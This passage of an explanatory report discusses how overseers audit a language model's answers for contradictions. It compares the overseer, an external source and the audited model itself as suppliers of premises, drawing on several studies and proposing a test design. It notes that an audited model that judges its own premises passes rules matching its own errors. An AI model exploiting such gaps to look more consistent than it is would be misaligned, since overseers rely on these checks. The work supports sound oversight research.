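On both datasets, the model did worse with the search results than with no evidence. On AVeriTeC, it scored 49 points lower with the search results than with the right evidence, a difference of 31 claims. Some of that loss may come from reasonable behaviour, since the dataset includes the verdict "not enough evidence" and the model would have lost marks for giving it when the search found nothing useful. The gap between no evidence and the right evidence was only four claims on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, differences that could be due to chance.

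*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found a similar result for biomedical claims. A trained classifier had an average F1 score of 0.547 with the claim alone, 0.386 with articles retrieved from the medical database PubMed, and 0.692 with the right evidence. Language models scored 0.331, 0.343 and 0.648 in the same three conditions. Neither study tested bridging premises or contradictions between answers, but both suggest that a comparison should include a condition with no supplied premises, because premises from a poor supplier could give worse results than no premises at all.

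### Why violation rates cannot rank suppliers

A violation rate can be misleading because it depends on which rules someone chose to write. Suppose a pharmacist writes 50 rules about drug interactions that she has seen models get wrong. The audited model accepts the condition of 40 rules and breaks 10 of those, a violation rate of 25%. The overseer then asks the model to write rules itself. It produces 400, many of them trivial, such as "if a patient must avoid all NSAIDs, that patient must avoid some medicines." It accepts the condition of 300 and breaks 12 of those, a rate of 4%.

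Both checks use the same answers from the model. Those answers violated the model's own rules more times than the pharmacist's, but at a much lower rate, because so many of the model's rules are hard to break. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that the pharmacist's rules were more effective or that the model was more consistent by its own standards.

Published figures have the same problem. Macaw's violation rate of about 27.5% on BeliefBank and the 13.0% implied by REFLEX's starting consistency on EntailmentBank use the same formula but different kinds of rules. The BeliefBank rules came largely from public databases and were applied to animals and plants. In the REFLEX test, the tested model generated the rules for each science question. Kassner and colleagues report that REFLEX's network for a question had more than 350 nodes on average, and a different model would have produced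 a different network. The two tests also used different models, so the gap between the rates could come from the models, the rules or the questions.

Redundant rules also distort the rate. *LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (2026) describes a talk in which the computer scientist Angela Bonifati reported that existing methods of generating consistency rules with language models produce several redundant rules, along with some that mean little in practice. If a model writes one rule in twelve wordings and breaks every version, the overseer will count twelve violations of the same rule.

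She could merge the duplicates and test both models on one shared list of rules, which would make the models' violation rates comparable. To compare suppliers, she needs a measure that doesn't depend on their rules, such as the number of real conflicts each supplier finds in the same set of answers.

### What ChatGPT's contradictions show about coverage

In 2023, Mündler and colleagues triggered a contradiction for 17.7% of the sentences in ChatGPT's encyclopedia-style text. The models are old, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

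The annotators could not verify 35.2% of those contradictions from online text, even after reading the relevant Wikipedia articles, including translated ones, and searching the web for what was missing. A fixed database would probably have settled fewer contradictions than this search did. However, the study doesn't test bridging premises. A database can supply the premise that ibuprofen is an NSAID even if it contains nothing about the patient, so a contradiction may be detectable even when neither answer can be verified.

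Coverage also depends on the model. People could not verify 20.5% of Vicuna-13B's contradictions, a smaller share than for ChatGPT, a stronger model, because Vicuna often contradicted itself about basic facts that were easy to look up. So a source that looks adequate in an audit of a weak model may not be adequate for a stronger one.

The number of contradictions Mündler and colleagues found depended heavily on how they prompted ChatGPT for the second sentence. Asking it to rephrase its original sentence triggered contradictions for only 0.2% of sentences. Asking it to continue the text gave 5.1%, having it write and answer questions gave 10.3%, and the fill-in-the-blank prompt gave 17.7%. A rephrased sentence tends to keep its meaning, while a free continuation often moves to another subject. Two audits can therefore produce very different rates for the same model if they collect its answers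 differently, whoever supplies the premises.

### Splitting the work between proposer and accepter

An overseer can have one party propose premises and another accept them. Proposing takes broad knowledge and accepting takes reliability, and different parties may be better at each. Whoever accepts a premise is its supplier, but the proposer determines which conflicts the check can find.

| Proposes | Accepts | Error this removes | Error that remains |
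|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | Overseer | False premises that the model believes | Facts the model never mentions |
| External source | Audited model | The model's omissions, where the source has the fact | False entries the model believes and true ones it denies |
| External source | Overseer | Outdated or mismatched entries that she recognises | Facts missing from the source |
| Model and source | Overseer | Facts that only one of the two leaves out | Facts that both leave out |

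When the model proposes premises and a person decides which to accept, the combination can do better than either supplier in the invented audit. Suppose the model proposes the right premise for 80 of the 100 conflicts, and accepting everything it proposed would produce 72 right flags and 150 wrong ones, with every wrong flag caused by a false premise. The overseer has a pharmacist review the premises behind these 222 flags. The pharmacist accepts 90% of the true premises and 10% of the false ones, which leaves about 65 right flags and 15 wrong ones, a precision of 81%. By comparison, the permissive supplier found only 54 of the conflicts, and the strict one had a precision of 78%. At two minutes a premise, the review takes at most seven and a half hours.

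The pharmacist should review each premise without seeing the answers it would make contradictory, and the set should include some premises that produced no flags, so that she doesn't judge a premise by what it would flag. Bonifati likewise argued that people need to stay involved when language models repair inconsistent data, because the repairs she tested were often wrong even when their format was valid.

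*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) takes facts from WordNet and from YAGO, a database of facts about people, places and other named things, and turns them into sentences such as "A poodle is a dog." It then combines these into rules, which a language-model judge filters. Some of the rules assume that neighbouring entries in a taxonomy exclude each other. That assumption could produce the rule "no doctor is a parent", which a good judge might remove. If the judge is the audited model, it will let through any false rule that matches its own errors. Another model may catch some of those rules, but its acceptance of a rule doesn't commit the audited model to it.

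Requiring two parties to accept each premise would further reduce the number of false premises, but the check would miss more conflicts. If the pharmacist accepts 90% of the true premises and the audited model accepts 80% of those, only 72% of the true premises remain. The overseer could instead keep the premises that only the pharmacist accepts and report their flags separately.

### The nearest existing comparison

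No published study appears to have compared the overseer, an external source and the audited model as suppliers of background facts for the same pairs of answers. The nearest is *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, October 2026), which tested AI agents that answer questions by writing database queries. It checked the queries against an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in a database and how they are related. If an ontology stated that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person, the check would correctly flag a query for Dublin's birth date. But if "population" were mistakenly left out of the ontology's list of properties, the check would wrongly flag a valid query for Dublin's population.

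Orzechowski and colleagues compared three kinds of ontology: one written by a database's publishers, one derived from the data by a program, and one written by Claude Opus 5.5 from a summary of the data. The same software turned each into checks on the same answers. On UniProt, a public database of proteins, the publishers' ontology flagged more correct answers than the data-derived one. It also flagged more correct answers than the ontologies Claude wrote from a summary with disguised names. Disguising the names made it harder for Claude to rely on its memory of UniProt. On the agents' real answers, flags from the publishers' ontology were only marginally more precise than random flags.

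This is a reason not to assume that premises from experts always produce the best flags. The experts wrote their ontology to describe a database, not to reject answers. The comparison also favours the other two in one respect, because the correct answers come from the same data that the derived ontology summarises. That ontology is therefore unlikely to reject them, and it would probably share any errors in the data. The study checked single answers instead of pairs, no person judged premises during the check, and Claude Opus 5.5 supplied premises about other models' answers instead of its own.

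### A direct comparison of the three suppliers

A direct test would keep the answers and the checker fixed and vary only the supplier.

1. The researchers collect the audited model's answers and choose the pairs before anyone supplies a premise. They add some pairs with conflicts they have planted, and report the results for those separately.
2. A pharmacist, a drug database and the audited model each supply premises for the same pairs, with the same limit on how many. The model does so in new conversations. A fourth condition has no supplied premises.
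3. One checker, built on a different model, receives each set with the same instructions and without the supplier's name.
4. Experts who don't know the supplier read every flag. They record whether the error is in answer A, answer B, the premise K or the inference, or whether the answers describe different situations. More than one may apply, and they can mark a premise as contested.
5. The same experts read a random sample of the pairs that got no flag, to estimate how many conflicts each supplier missed.

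Orzechowski and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and statistical tests before examining the test answers, and recorded "unknown" separately when a check lacked the evidence to decide. Both precautions would be useful here. If the audited model neither accepts nor rejects a premise, counting the pair as free of conflict would make the model look more consistent than the evidence shows.

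The fourth step shows how many flags come from wrong answers, which a flag rate alone doesn't measure. The pharmacist and the model might each produce 50 flags, but the experts might find a wrong answer behind 45 of the pharmacist's and only 30 of the model's, with the model's other 20 caused by false premises. Those 20 would still be errors by the model, but in its premises rather than in the advice the overseer was checking.

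The test would have to be large. If 1% of pairs hide a conflict, 1,000 pairs contain about ten, and the permissive and strict suppliers from the invented audit would find about five and four of them, too close to tell apart. With 10,000 pairs the difference would be clear, but the missed conflicts would be hard to count, because a random sample of 500 unflagged pairs would contain about three of the 64 that the strict supplier misses. Planted conflicts avoid this problem because the researchers know where they are. But Orzechowski and colleagues caution that results from artificial faults don't always hold for real ones, and a conflict invented for a test may depend on a more obvious premise than one a model produces by mistake.
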